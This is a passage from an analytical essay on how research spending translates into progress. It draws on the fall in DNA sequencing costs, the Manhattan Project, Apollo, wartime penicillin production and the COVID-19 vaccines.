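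Sequencing costs reached the $100,000 target on schedule, almost to the month. NHGRI put the cost per genome at $108,000 in July 2009 and $70,000 that October, five years after the first awards. Costs did not reach the $1,000 target, due around 2014, until February 2019.

### The missing private spending

Companies did much of the work of developing sequencing technology, and their spending, which is not in NHGRI's accounts, may have been far larger than its grants. Limn's *The Genomic Open* reports that Applied Biosystems, which made the Human Genome Project's capillary machines, sold a billion dollars' worth of sequencers in 1999. If the company had spent a tenth of that on research, a share assumed only for illustration, it would have outspent NHGRI's technology grants about four to one.

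Private effort very likely grew before the steep fall in costs. Applied Biosystems had a monopoly during the Human Genome Project. Within a few years, 454, Solexa, Agencourt, Helicos, Complete Genomics and Ion Torrent were competing to replace its machines. Roche bought 454, Illumina bought Solexa, and Applied Biosystems bought Agencourt. The growth from one serious manufacturer to half a dozen suggests that spending rose, but we can't infer from the number of firms whether it doubled or grew tenfold.

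Nobody can calculate r, the doublings in performance per doubling of research input, without knowing total research spending, including spending by companies. Between October 2007 and October 2011, the cost of sequencing a genome halved almost ten times. If NHGRI's technology funding were the only input and had continued at $22 million a year, the cumulative total would have risen from about $400 million to $490 million, less than a third of a doubling, and r would be about 34. If company research had made the total grow fourfold over those years, r would be about 5, and if the total had grown thirtyfold, r would be about 2.

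Even complete accounts would leave two difficulties. Much of the research behind the fall took place before 2007, so comparing the gains of 2008 with the spending of 2008 gives the wrong answer. NHGRI also recorded what its centres paid, which included the manufacturers' profits, so some of the fall in cost may have come from competition reducing those profits. The high r from a naive calculation is therefore not evidence that spending on sequencing research had extraordinary returns. The case does show that a new method can make the next improvements much cheaper to find, even when improvements to the old one have become scarce.

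### Why the decline slowed

People noticed the slowdown early. Grant reported in *Price Drop for Sequencing Slows* that the cost had levelled off and had gone up between April and October 2012. In NHGRI's table, it rose from $5,901 to $6,618 over that period, then stayed between about $4,000 and $6,600 until spring 2015.

The easy improvements may have run out again, as they had for Sanger sequencing by 2004, but the drop of 2015 counts against this as a full explanation. The cost fell by two thirds in a single quarter. This drop came with Illumina's HiSeq X Ten, a set of machines that used largely unchanged chemistry and raised output by running many instruments in parallel. A method at its technical limit would not have had room for such a large gain from scale. The slow progress after 2015 fits the idea better, though it also fits the other explanations.

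Illumina's market position is a more likely cause of the plateau before 2015. Shendure and colleagues observe that both the pace of improvement and the competition have slackened since 2012. At the start of 2013, NHGRI stopped collecting figures on 454's machines and on SOLiD, the Applied Biosystems line, because Illumina's had taken over production sequencing. A company without close rivals can keep the savings from cheaper manufacturing as profit, so the technology can improve while customers' costs stay the same. The timing fits this explanation, but rivals may instead have left because Illumina's technology had become too good to catch, and improvement may have slowed for other reasons. Data on Illumina's manufacturing costs would help distinguish these explanations by showing whether its margins widened.

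Costs outside the machine must also have mattered more as sequencing became cheaper. Suppose that labour, sample preparation and overheads come to $300 a genome. They would be a negligible part of a $7 million total but half of a $600 total, which even a machine that cost nothing to run could only halve. Shendure and colleagues put the price of sequencing a trillion bases in 2017 at "a few thousand dollars", enough for 11 genomes at NHGRI's standard of 30 readings per base. If a few thousand means $4,000, that is about $360 per genome, while NHGRI's figures for the second half of that year were $1,134 and $1,844. The gap suggests that most of the cost lay outside the machine, although the two estimates may define the cost of a run differently. NHGRI merged its cost categories in 2009, so its published series does not show how the shares changed.

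Public effort had also declined. NHGRI's technology awards shrank from $38 million in 2004 to $6.7 million in 2016, according to NHGRI's *Extramural Research News Features*, and the budget of its sequencing centres had fallen to $60 million by then. Some of the plateau may therefore reflect less effort rather than greater recalcitrance, depending on what the companies spent.

The last part of the curve is too noisy to distinguish among these explanations. Costs rose from $512 in November 2020 to $851 three months later, then fell to $454. By 2022 the centres had almost stopped producing. Their output in each of the last two quarters would have covered about 23 human genomes, compared with about 18,000 in the busiest quarter of 2019. Both quarters have exactly the same output and cost ($525), so the final entry may repeat the one before it. If the series ended in May 2021, the halving time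 since October 2015 would be 46 months instead of 63. Either way, progress was far slower than between 2007 and 2011.

### List prices and full costs

Illumina claimed to have reached the $1,000 genome in January 2014, when it launched the HiSeq X Ten at $10 million a set. Bio-IT World's *2014's Turning Points in Genomics* (2015) points out that electricity and a decent wage for the technicians would almost certainly have pushed the real cost above $1,000. NHGRI's figure for the cost per genome was still $5,731 in October 2014, partly because its centres had not yet adopted the new machines. It first fell below $1,000 five years after Illumina's announcement.

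The price a customer pays can differ from NHGRI's figures. In *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, Wetterstrand and LoTempio note that a company which only supplies data may charge less than NHGRI's centres spent. Hospitals may need to pay more because clinical standards are higher. A cancer laboratory that compares a tumour with healthy tissue may need to read each base more than 90 times, at least three times NHGRI's standard.

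Rival sequencers from Pacific Biosciences and Oxford Nanopore, which produce much longer reads, complicate the comparison further. Around 2020, sequencing a genome on one of these machines cost more than $1,000, but the buyer could assemble it with less help from a reference genome. In the last round of its technology programme, NHGRI gave four of its eight awards to nanopore work, and Bio-IT World's *NIH Announces Last Round of Advanced DNA Sequencing Grants* (2014) lists Illumina itself among the recipients.

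NHGRI's cost series stops in May 2022, as does the copy in Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing*, so no comparable figure exists for 2025 or 2026. Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that a single curve will replace the series, because laboratories now choose among products that differ in accuracy and read length. A manufacturer's advertised price can extend the series only if it includes the labour, equipment and overheads that NHGRI counted.

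Even a full production cost would leave out the work of interpreting the sequence. Switzerland Omics, a small organisation with an interest in the matter, argues that interpretation has replaced sequencing as the main obstacle to using DNA data. NHGRI excluded this work from all its figures. That made little difference when the data cost millions of dollars, but it could now hide a large part of the cost of a useful genome.

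## The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme

The Manhattan Project produced the first atomic bombs in 1945, and the Apollo programme put the first people on the moon in 1969. The US government paid for both and left accounts of what they cost, whereas much of what was spent developing sequencing machines is unknown because companies did the research. In a 2009 Congressional Research Service report, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, Deborah Stine compared both programmes with federal energy research.

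| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Energy research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal years | 1942–46 | 1960–73 | 1974–2008 |
| Total cost (2008 dollars) | $22 billion | $98 billion | $118 billion |
| Average per year | $4 billion | $7 billion | $3 billion |
| Peak share of federal spending | 1.0% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Peak share of GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Energy research cost more than either of the other two programmes, and between 1975 and 1980 it averaged $7 billion a year, as much as Apollo. Yet people generally regard it as the least successful of the three. The Congressional Research Service emphasises the difference in goals. The other two programmes each had a single target and one customer, the government, which would accept almost any price. Energy researchers had to make supplies cleaner, more varied and cheap enough for private buyers, aims that sometimes conflicted. A synthetic fuel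 that works but costs twice as much as oil has failed. The comparison cannot show how much the goals mattered, though, because energy research also took a much smaller share of the economy.

### From approval to test

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Germany in December 1938. A neutron that splits a uranium nucleus releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei in turn. If enough material is close together, an amount known as the critical mass, this chain reaction sustains itself. The American effort to turn it into a weapon went through these stages:

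- **9 October 1941:** President Roosevelt authorised research and development but not production.
- **19 January 1942:** With the country now at war, he gave tentative approval for a bomb.
- **28 December 1942:** He approved full-scale plants.
- **17 July 1944:** The project gave up its simpler design for a plutonium bomb.
- **16 July 1945:** It tested a plutonium bomb at Alamogordo, New Mexico.
- **6 and 9 August 1945:** The United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki.

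The test came 45 months after the first approval, close to when Vannevar Bush, who oversaw the government's wartime science, had predicted. According to the Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb*, he told Roosevelt in December 1942 that bombs were possible in the first half of 1945 but unlikely sooner. The test took place 16 days after that period ended.

The cost forecasts were much worse. An early estimate put the whole project at about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, but it had cost $2.2 billion by the end of 1946, about 15 times as much. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, by the spring of 1942 the project had gone from having too little money and no deadlines to having plenty of money and too little time. From then on, its managers could respond to unexpected difficulties by spending more. In February 1944 congressional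 leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding without knowing what it was for.

Estimates of the Manhattan Project's cost in modern money vary more than the original accounts do. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, gives $30 billion in 2012 dollars because he adjusts for production workers' wages instead of general prices. Sources also disagree on the peak year. The Congressional Research Service gives 1946, but Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives 1944, which is more plausible because the project had spent $1.9 billion of its $2.2 billion by the end of 1945.

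### Four routes to a bomb's material

The physics left a difficult manufacturing problem. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that readily sustains an explosive chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves almost identically in chemical reactions, so separating the two depends on a slight difference in weight. In early 1942 the project had three ways to do this and a fourth that avoided the separation altogether:

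- Gaseous diffusion pumps a uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster.
- The electromagnetic method sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter atoms more sharply.
- A centrifuge spins the gas so that the heavier molecules drift outwards.
- A reactor, then called a pile, turns some uranium-238 into plutonium. Plutonium also works in a bomb, and because it is a different element, chemists can extract it.

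A review in May 1942 found no clear leader among the four methods of producing fissile material and recommended pushing all of them towards full production, according to the Department of Energy's *Difficult Choices*. That November the project's managers cancelled the centrifuge. They took the other three to full scale without building pilot plants first, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts.

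Experts disagreed about the remaining methods. A committee under Warren Lewis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ranked gaseous diffusion first and doubted that the electromagnetic method could produce enough uranium-235 to matter. James Conant, another of the project's scientific leaders, wanted a large electromagnetic plant anyway, because a gaseous diffusion plant would deliver nothing until all of it was running. They compromised on a plant of intermediate size. By the end of 1945 the electromagnetic plant had cost $478 million, nearly as much as the $512 million for gaseous diffusion.

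Backing several methods at once is faster and safer than backing one, but it is expensive. Suppose each of four methods has an independent 50% chance of working in time. One method gives a 50% chance of success, two give 75%, three give 87.5% and four give about 94%. If each method costs the same, the fourth adds only an eighth as much to the chance of success as the first. This is another case of "stepping on toes", but here the managers deliberately accepted the loss. They also spent $27 million on heavy water plants in case graphite proved unsuitable for slowing neutrons in the reactors. Graphite worked, and the project made little use of the heavy water during the war.

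The accounts also show that little of the money went to research. The production sites at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington state took 84% of the spending to the end of 1945. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, took 4%, and a separate budget line for research and development took another 4%. Adding the research laboratory at Oak Ridge brings the total for research to about 9%, or $171 million. Wellerstein also finds that nearly three quarters of the spending went on plant rather than operations. He concludes that the bomb was arguably more a project of industrial production than of scientific research.

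However, the 9% figure understates research input. Since the project skipped pilot plants, its engineers had to test the processes by building and running full-scale plants, so some of the construction money paid for experiments. Counting the whole $1.9 billion as research would overstate the input by even more. The same difficulty arose with the Human Genome Project, whose budget also covered both production and learning.

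### The turn to implosion

Los Alamos first planned to use a gun in both its uranium and plutonium bombs, firing one piece of the material into another to make a critical mass. The design was simple, and the laboratory gave little priority to an alternative called implosion, in which surrounding explosives squeeze a ball of material until it becomes critical. Seth Neddermeyer, who ran the early implosion tests, could not get the material to collapse evenly. In late 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that a much faster collapse would solve this problem and use less plutonium, and the laboratory began to take implosion more seriously.

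In the summer of 1944, measurements on plutonium from a reactor at Oak Ridge confirmed that it contained plutonium-240, which would start the chain reaction too early and melt the two pieces of plutonium in a gun-type bomb before they came together. The project abandoned the plutonium gun on 17 July, and Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, reorganised Los Alamos around implosion. According to the Department of Energy, an implosion weapon looked like a long shot at that point. Without one, the plutonium from Hanford, a site that cost $390 million, would have been useless for the war.

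The laboratory tested an implosion bomb 364 days later. In autumn 1944 its staff had estimated that the first weapon would explode with the force of 1,000 tons of TNT, and by April 1945 new calculations had raised this to about 5,000 tons, according to the Department of Energy. The early bombs were equivalent to about 20,000 tons. A large budget allowed the laboratory to switch to implosion quickly, but Neddermeyer's earlier work on the method, which few people had thought they would need, also helped.

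### A jump of seven thousand years

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* measures explosive power as the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of a given explosive. Chemical explosives had risen from roughly 0.5 to 2 on this scale over about a thousand years when the first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500.

The rise from 0.5 to 2 took two doublings, at about 500 years each. The rise from 2 to 4,500 took about eleven more, which would have needed about 5,600 years at the same pace. AI Impacts uses more exact dates and values and estimates that the jump equalled around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Records of early explosives are patchy, but other ways of drawing the trend still give more than 3,000 years. The measure slightly understates the jump because it includes the whole weight of a nuclear bomb but only the explosive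 material in a conventional one.

Measured by cost, there is no clear jump at all. AI Impacts estimates these costs, in 2014 dollars, for the explosive force of one ton of TNT:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, cost of one more bomb | $16,800 |
| Atomic bomb, 1946, including development and plants | $111,000 |

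These figures are rough. The cost of one more bomb comes from an anecdote in which the pilot of the Nagasaki mission told an admiral that his bomb had cost about $25 million. The figures for conventional bombs count only the explosive, so they are too low. The average for atomic bombs is also too low, because AI Impacts treats Brookings' total of $20 billion as 2014 dollars when it is in 1996 dollars. None of this changes the broad result that in 1946 an atomic bomb was thousands of times more powerful than a conventional bomb of the same weight, but did not clearly deliver more explosive force for the money.

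The model of returns to research fits such a case poorly, because it assumes that each addition to research produces some improvement. Someone tracking the power of explosives would have seen no effect from the project until the test, when nearly all the improvement arrived at once. People inside the project could have tracked steadier measures, such as the amount of enriched uranium produced.

### The physics of fission and the scale of spending

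Unprecedented spending on the atomic bomb preceded an unprecedented jump in explosive energy per kilogram, but Grace (2015) argues in *What's up with nuclear weapons?* that the size of the jump came from physics. Even the weakest nuclear fuel releases far more energy per kilogram than the best chemical one. In her table, completely fissioned uranium yields about 17 million times as much energy as the same weight of TNT. The first bombs released only about one four-thousandth of that for their total weight, which was still far more than any chemical explosive.

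A new technology can start out worse than the old one and overtake it gradually. Grace thinks nuclear weapons could not have done so, because a bomb needs a critical mass to explode at all. A reader commented on her essay that weak nuclear weapons are possible. The United States later built one with the force of only 10 tons of TNT, and a bomb made with poor plutonium can blow itself apart before it releases much energy. Another commenter replied that such weapons are also small, so their power per kilogram may not be so low. The objection weakens the claim that feeble bombs were impossible, but even a design with a tenth of the first bombs' power per kilogram would have been about 450 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT.

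Germany's case shows that knowing the principles was not enough to build a bomb without heavy spending. In June 1942 its leaders considered a large bomb programme and decided against it, partly because they expected it to take three or four years and partly because they needed the labour and materials elsewhere. Their estimate was reasonable, since the United States, with far greater resources, needed another 37 months to test a bomb, and Germany had surrendered by then. Wellerstein judges that German scientists were not too far behind in their understanding, despite several mistakes, but that Germany never came close to industrial production.

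The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. Spies had given it extensive information about the Manhattan Project, and everyone now knew that a bomb could work, but it still had to build its own plants to produce the material. The four years are an uncertain guide to how long this took, because Soviet scientists had begun some work during the war and the country was recovering from invasion. But the case suggests that a country that knows a working design still needs time to produce the material for it.

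These cases suggest that physics determined how large the jump would be and spending determined when it came. The date also depended on chance, since physicists discovered fission less than a year before the war began. Grace suggests that the rush may also explain the poor cost figures. If atomic bombs could have been very cheap for their power, a government at war could spend more to get them sooner, until they were about as expensive as ordinary explosives. In that case, the high cost in 1946 reflects American haste more than the difficulty of the problem.

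In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Martin and Halina give another reason the funding was so effective. By 1942 physicists had already discovered the principles behind the bomb, leaving a narrow engineering problem with an obvious test of success. In general artificial intelligence, they argue, researchers agree on neither the principles of intelligence nor how to recognise success. Their claim that no AI project was close to Manhattan-scale funding is out of date, but the contrast in goals does not depend on it.

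They somewhat overstate how settled the science was. In November 1941 an American committee put the critical mass of uranium-235, which determined how large the plants had to be, anywhere between 2 and 100 kilograms. It estimated that separating enough uranium would cost $50 million to $100 million, but the separation plants cost about $1 billion. The plutonium problem of 1944 was also a surprise. But physicists knew that a chain reaction was possible in principle, which made it reasonable to keep spending when such estimates proved wrong.

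### Apollo's eight years

Congress decided to fund Apollo in 1961, after the Soviet Union put the first human into space. Astronauts landed on the moon in July 1969, and five more landings followed by December 1972. The programme cost $19.4 billion before adjusting for inflation, including $6.4 billion for the Saturn V rockets, $3.7 billion for the main spacecraft and $2.2 billion for the lunar landers. At its height it employed about 400,000 people, most of them at contractors. The National Park Service gives a figure of over 130,000 for the Manhattan Project.

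Spending peaked in fiscal 1966, when $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion went to Apollo. The first landing came three years later, so, as with sequencing, much of the spending came well before the results.

Part of that money went on solving problems by trial and error. The Saturn V's first stage had five F-1 engines, which burned kerosene with liquid oxygen. In early tests, combustion instability destroyed some of these engines within a fraction of a second. A small disturbance in the flame could start a pressure wave that swept around the combustion chamber. The wave changed how the fuel burned, which strengthened the wave until the heat and vibration wrecked the engine. Nobody at the time could calculate which design would prevent this.

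The waves appeared unpredictably, and an engine might run well several times before one destroyed it. The engineers therefore started the waves themselves by setting off small explosive charges in running engines, and measured how long the waves lasted so that they could compare designs. They varied the pattern of holes through which the fuel and oxygen entered and added metal baffles that divided the surface around the holes into compartments. After about 2,000 full-scale tests, they had an engine in which the waves died out in about a tenth of a second.

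Money was unusually effective here because it bought more trials and each trial had a clear result. Scientists still lacked a complete theory of the instability when the engine flew. The solution applied mainly to this engine, so one of a different size or design could need its own series of tests. A programme can reach its target this way without making the next engine much easier to develop.

### After the target

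Funding for both programmes fell quickly after its peak, but their technologies developed differently. After the last moon landing in December 1972, nobody travelled beyond low Earth orbit for more than fifty years. NASA promoted the Space Shuttle as a cheap way to reach orbit, but it cost more per kilogram than the Saturn V. Launch costs fell substantially only in the 2010s, when SpaceX introduced cheaper rockets and began to reuse parts of them.

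Reduced funding explains some of this stagnation. Once astronauts had reached the moon, the government had little reason to keep paying for trips there, and no private customer wanted them. But NASA went on spending heavily on the Shuttle, so a lack of funding cannot fully explain why launch costs stayed high. Apollo's managers had aimed to reach the moon by the end of the decade. A rocket that flew once was good enough for that, and the programme had done little to make launches cheaper.

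The American government still wanted more nuclear weapons after 1945, and in 1946 it created the Atomic Energy Commission to manage the work. AI Impacts roughly estimates that a 2013 American plan for about 3,000 weapons would cost $400 per ton of TNT equivalent, about a fortieth of the cost per ton of building one more bomb in 1946. Each weapon would cost about a seventeenth as much as the 1946 bomb and have up to two and a half times the force. Some of the planned weapons may be refurbished old ones, so the true improvement could be smaller. The improvement also followed decades of further spending, which a Brookings study put at more than $5 trillion for American nuclear weapons as a whole by 1998. The Manhattan Project's plants made it easier to continue because they could keep producing material after the first bombs, whereas each Saturn V could fly only once.

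## Penicillin and the COVID-19 vaccines

In 1941 the United States did not have enough penicillin to treat one patient, but in 1945 it made more than six trillion units. In 2020 COVID-19 vaccines went from a published genetic sequence to a first authorisation in less than eleven months. In both emergencies governments backed several approaches at once, as the managers of the Manhattan Project had. But wartime chemists failed to synthesise penicillin, and researchers have looked for an HIV vaccine for more than forty years without success.

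### Better moulds and bigger tanks

In 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist in London, noticed that a mould was killing the bacteria around it. He named the active substance penicillin but could not purify it, and few people worked on it during the 1930s. Howard Florey's group at Oxford took it up in 1939, showed that it cured infected mice, and in February 1941 gave it to a policeman with a severe infection. The policeman improved within days but died after the supply ran out. Costello (1966), in *Patents in the Antibiotic Industry*, estimates that turning Fleming's discovery into a workable drug cost about $75,000. Progress was therefore slow in the 1930s at least as much because of a lack of effort as because the problem was hard, although others, including the London biochemist Harold Raistrick, had also tried to purify penicillin and failed.

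Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley took the mould to the United States in July 1941 because British industry was fully occupied with the war. A Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, began work the day after they arrived, according to the USDA Agricultural Research Service's *Penicillin*. The mould produced very little penicillin, but the laboratory's staff found several ways to get more.

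One improvement was adding corn steep liquor, a by-product of processing maize, to the mould's broth. This raised the yield tenfold, according to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*. The laboratory had been looking for uses for the liquor and tried it in almost all its fermentation work.

Another was to grow the mould in deep tanks. At Oxford it had grown as a mat on the surface of shallow broth in small vessels, and workers had to fill, seed, check and harvest each one separately. In a deep tank, pumps force sterile air through the broth while paddles stir it, so the mould grows throughout. A 10,000-gallon tank holds as much broth as nearly 38,000 one-litre flasks, and workers need to seed it only once. DNA sequencing later made a similar gain when machines began reading millions of fragments at once.

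Fleming's mould produced only traces of penicillin in a tank, so Kenneth Raper's team at Peoria tested other strains. They found one that worked and then asked for soil samples from around the world, but the best mould came from a cantaloupe in a Peoria market in 1943. Scientists at Cold Spring Harbor in New York irradiated it with X-rays, a Minnesota group screened the mutants, and a Wisconsin team grew the most promising. Wisconsin botanists then exposed the best one to ultraviolet light and selected again. Raper recalled these yields in an interview that the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *D-Day invasion was bolstered by UW–Madison penicillin project* (2017) quotes:

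| Stage | Units of penicillin per millilitre |
|---|---|
| British process, 1941 | 4 |
| Peoria, Christmas 1941 | 40 |
| Cantaloupe mould as found | 100 |
| Best selection from it | 250 |
| X-ray mutant | 500 |
| Ultraviolet mutant | 900 |

Money and staff helped because laboratories could test many moulds at once and each test gave a clear result. Heatley had devised a way to measure penicillin by how wide an area a sample cleared on a plate of bacteria. The rounds of mutation had to run in sequence, though, because each started from the best mould of the previous round. The gains also shrank, from tenfold at first to 1.8-fold at the end. Fishing out would produce this pattern, but nobody recorded how much work each gain took. Luck also played a part, as *Penicillium chrysogenum, a Vintage Model with a Cutting-Edge Profile in Biotechnology* (Fierro, Vaca and colleagues, 2022) reports that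 many genetic features that favour high output were already present in the cantaloupe mould.

### A three-hundredfold rise in two years

The American Chemical Society puts US penicillin output at 21 billion units in 1943, 1,663 billion in 1944 and more than 6,800 billion in 1945. At 300,000 units a day, a usual dose in the 1950s, the 1943 output was enough for 70,000 days of treatment and the 1945 output for about 23 million. HistoryNet gives slightly different figures for 1944 and 1945.

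Better moulds explain only part of the rise. Fierro and colleagues note that the Wisconsin team released the ultraviolet mutant late in 1945, too late to contribute much. If factories averaged 40 units per millilitre in 1943 and 500 in 1945, yield would account for a 12.5-fold increase, leaving a factor of about 26. Purification at first lost up to two thirds of the penicillin, so ending that loss completely would have at most tripled output. The volume of broth must then have grown at least eightfold. These factory averages are guesses, but they suggest that construction was nearly as important as biology.

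The War Production Board, which allocated materials in wartime, took charge of expanding penicillin production in 1943. It investigated more than 175 companies, chose 21 and gave them priority for building supplies. Much of the money was private. *The Search for Synthetic Penicillin during World War II* (Swann, 1983) reports that thirteen companies built plants at their own expense, four relied entirely on government money and two used both. Pfizer opened the first large deep-tank plant in March 1944. The company already had some experience with the method, having made citric acid since 1923 by growing a different mould in tanks. The firms still had to cool the tanks and stop the broth from foaming when they pumped air through it.

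The price of penicillin continued to fall after the war. 100,000 units cost $20 in 1943 and less than ten cents in 1949. American firms produced about twenty times as much penicillin in 1949 as in 1945.

### The attempt at synthesis

Many chemists expected to synthesize penicillin instead of growing it from mould. Factories had once extracted B vitamins from natural materials, until chemists learned to make them more cheaply, and Merck, one of the main drug companies involved, thought the same would happen with penicillin. *Science*, a report in Time magazine, estimated that a thousand chemists in 39 American and British laboratories spent $20 million on synthesis during the war. That is more than 250 times Costello's estimate for the British work that produced a usable drug. It is also nearly seven times the value of all the penicillin that American manufacturers made in 1943, which Welch's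 *Certification of Antibiotics* puts at about $3 million.

The chemists began without knowing how the atoms in penicillin were arranged. Their samples were impure, and the British and American moulds made two different versions of the molecule. Late in 1943 Ernst Chain and Edward Abraham at Oxford proposed that it contained an unusual ring of four atoms, but Merck's chemists could not confirm this. X-ray studies confirmed it in 1945, as Short (2021) describes in *Antibacterial Warfare*. Synthesis remained difficult because the ring breaks easily and the usual methods of closing one were harsh enough to destroy it. By December 1945 there was still no practical way to synthesize penicillin, and the US government withdrew its support.

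A team under Vincent du Vigneaud in New York made some synthetic penicillin soon after the war, as Time reported then, but far too little for manufacturing. John Sheehan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced the first practical synthesis in 1957, after nine years of work. He used a reagent that could close the ring at room temperature. Even then, fermentation was cheaper, and manufacturers still grow penicillin in tanks.

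The fermentation and synthesis efforts had the same deadline and the same customer, but very different recalcitrance. A mould that produced twice as much penicillin was useful immediately and gave researchers a better starting point, whereas a synthesis that lacked only the last ring produced no drug. Extra chemists could try more reactions, but they did not know penicillin's structure for certain until 1945.

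Costello argues that the synthesis programme also delayed mass production. The Department of Agriculture held key patents on growing the mould in tanks and licensed them for free, whereas a company that found a synthetic route could patent it. He notes that nine drug firms paid for their own synthesis research under government contracts, even though public money was available. Patents probably did attract them, but the foaming and purification problems would have taken time to solve anyway, and many of the chemists could have done little to help. It was reasonable in 1942 to pay for both routes.

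### From sequence to authorisation

*Rapid growth in the COVID-19 era* compares scientific collaboration during the pandemic with the wartime work on penicillin. The two efforts faced almost opposite obstacles. By 1942 doctors had good evidence that penicillin worked but could not get enough of it, whereas in 2020 companies could make a trial vaccine within weeks but did not know whether it would protect anyone.

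- **11 January 2020:** Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus.
- **7 February:** The American company Moderna finished its first batch of vaccine for human trials.
- **16 March:** The first volunteer received it.
- **27 July:** Moderna began its large trial, and so did Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech.
- **9 November:** Pfizer and BioNTech announced that their vaccine was more than 90% effective.
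- **2 December:** Britain authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine.
- **11 and 18 December:** The United States authorised that vaccine and then Moderna's.

Britain authorised a COVID-19 vaccine 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published. The fastest earlier vaccine, against mumps, had taken about four years in the 1960s. Moderna designed its vaccine and made the first batch in 27 days, 8% of the time it took to get American authorisation. Testing took up most of the rest, so designing the vaccine instantly would have saved less than a month.

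### What Operation Warp Speed paid for

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed, its programme to speed up vaccines and treatments, in May 2020. Its budget was about $10 billion at first and about $18 billion by October. The main vaccine commitments by the middle of August were:

| Developer | Type | US commitment | US authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna | mRNA | $2.5 billion | December 2020 |
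| Pfizer–BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion | December 2020 |
| Janssen | viral vector | $1.5 billion | February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca–Oxford | viral vector | up to $1.2 billion | never |
| Novavax | protein | $1.6 billion | July 2022 |
| Sanofi–GSK | protein | up to $2.1 billion | never |

All six vaccines aimed to make the immune system recognise the spike, the protein the virus uses to enter cells. An mRNA vaccine delivers genetic instructions for the spike, which the body's cells then make. A viral-vector vaccine delivers the instructions inside a harmless virus, and a protein vaccine contains the spike itself. Backing two vaccines of each type meant the programme could still succeed if one type failed. But if the spike had been the wrong target, all six would have failed.

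Companies normally finish a small safety trial before they pay for a larger one, and they wait for good results before they build production lines. This avoids spending money on a vaccine that does not work, but it adds years. In 2020, companies combined or overlapped the early trials, and regulators reviewed data as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete application. Manufacturers bought equipment and made doses while the trials were running, although they would have had to throw the doses away if a vaccine had failed.

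Government money covered much, but not all, of that risk. Pfizer declined American development funding, and its contract paid only for doses of an authorised vaccine. It therefore risked its own money on production, with a guaranteed buyer if the vaccine was authorised.

Early manufacturing saved months. By the end of December 2020, less than three weeks after the first American authorisation, the government had distributed about 12 million doses. Production still fell short of plans, and Pfizer halved its 2020 forecast of 100 million doses worldwide, partly because raw materials were slow to arrive. Only about 2.8 million Americans had received a dose by the end of the year, compared with a target of 20 million, so for a while supply was no longer the main limit.

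### Waiting for people to fall ill

The large trials could not finish until enough participants had caught the disease. Pfizer and BioNTech recruited about 43,000 people and gave half the vaccine and half a placebo. The participants then went about their normal lives while researchers counted the COVID-19 cases in each group. The final analysis included 162 cases in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. The groups were almost equal in size, so the vaccine prevented about 95% of cases (1 − 8/162).

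If the vaccine works well, nearly all the cases come from the placebo group, and the wait is roughly

time = cases needed ÷ (people on placebo × share who fall ill each month)

If 20,000 people receive a placebo and 0.4% of them fall ill each month, it takes two months to reach 160 cases. Doubling the size of the trial halves the wait, so money can shorten this stage. The infection rate matters just as much. Moderna reported 95 cases on 16 November and 196 two weeks later because infections in the United States were rising quickly, and a successful lockdown would have delayed the result.

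Money could not shorten some other waits. Pfizer's two doses were three weeks apart. The US regulator also wanted at least half the participants followed for two months after their last dose, because most serious side effects of vaccines appear within that time. Even if Pfizer had recruited everyone on the first day of the trial, 27 July, it could not have met this condition before the middle of October. It applied for authorisation on 20 November. Unlimited money for recruitment could have saved at most about five weeks of the nearly four months between the start of the trial and the application.

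This is a serial bottleneck, but its length depended partly on how much certainty people wanted. Russia approved a vaccine in August 2020 before any large trial. Some researchers proposed deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers, which would have removed the wait for natural infections. Britain began the first study that deliberately infected volunteers only in March 2021, after scientists produced a suitable strain and obtained ethical approval. A study of a few dozen healthy young adults would also have provided little evidence about rare side effects or protection in old people.

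### Thirty years before the eleven months

Work on mRNA had begun decades earlier. Researchers showed in 1990 that mRNA injected into mice could make their cells produce a chosen protein. But the body treated foreign mRNA as a sign of infection and attacked it. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman reported that changing one of the mRNA's chemical building blocks greatly reduced this reaction. The mRNA also needed protection on its way into cells. The tiny fat droplets that provide it came from research on other drugs, the first of which was approved in 2018.

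Scientists had also worked on the spike, which changes shape when the virus enters a cell. The most useful antibodies recognise the shape it has before that, but spikes made in a laboratory tend to flip into the later one. American researchers studying MERS, a related disease that appeared in 2012, found that replacing two of the protein's building blocks with a stiffer one kept the spike in its earlier shape. They published the method in 2017, and three years later Moderna, Pfizer–BioNTech, Janssen and Novavax all used the same change. It helped but was not essential, since AstraZeneca's vaccine worked without it.

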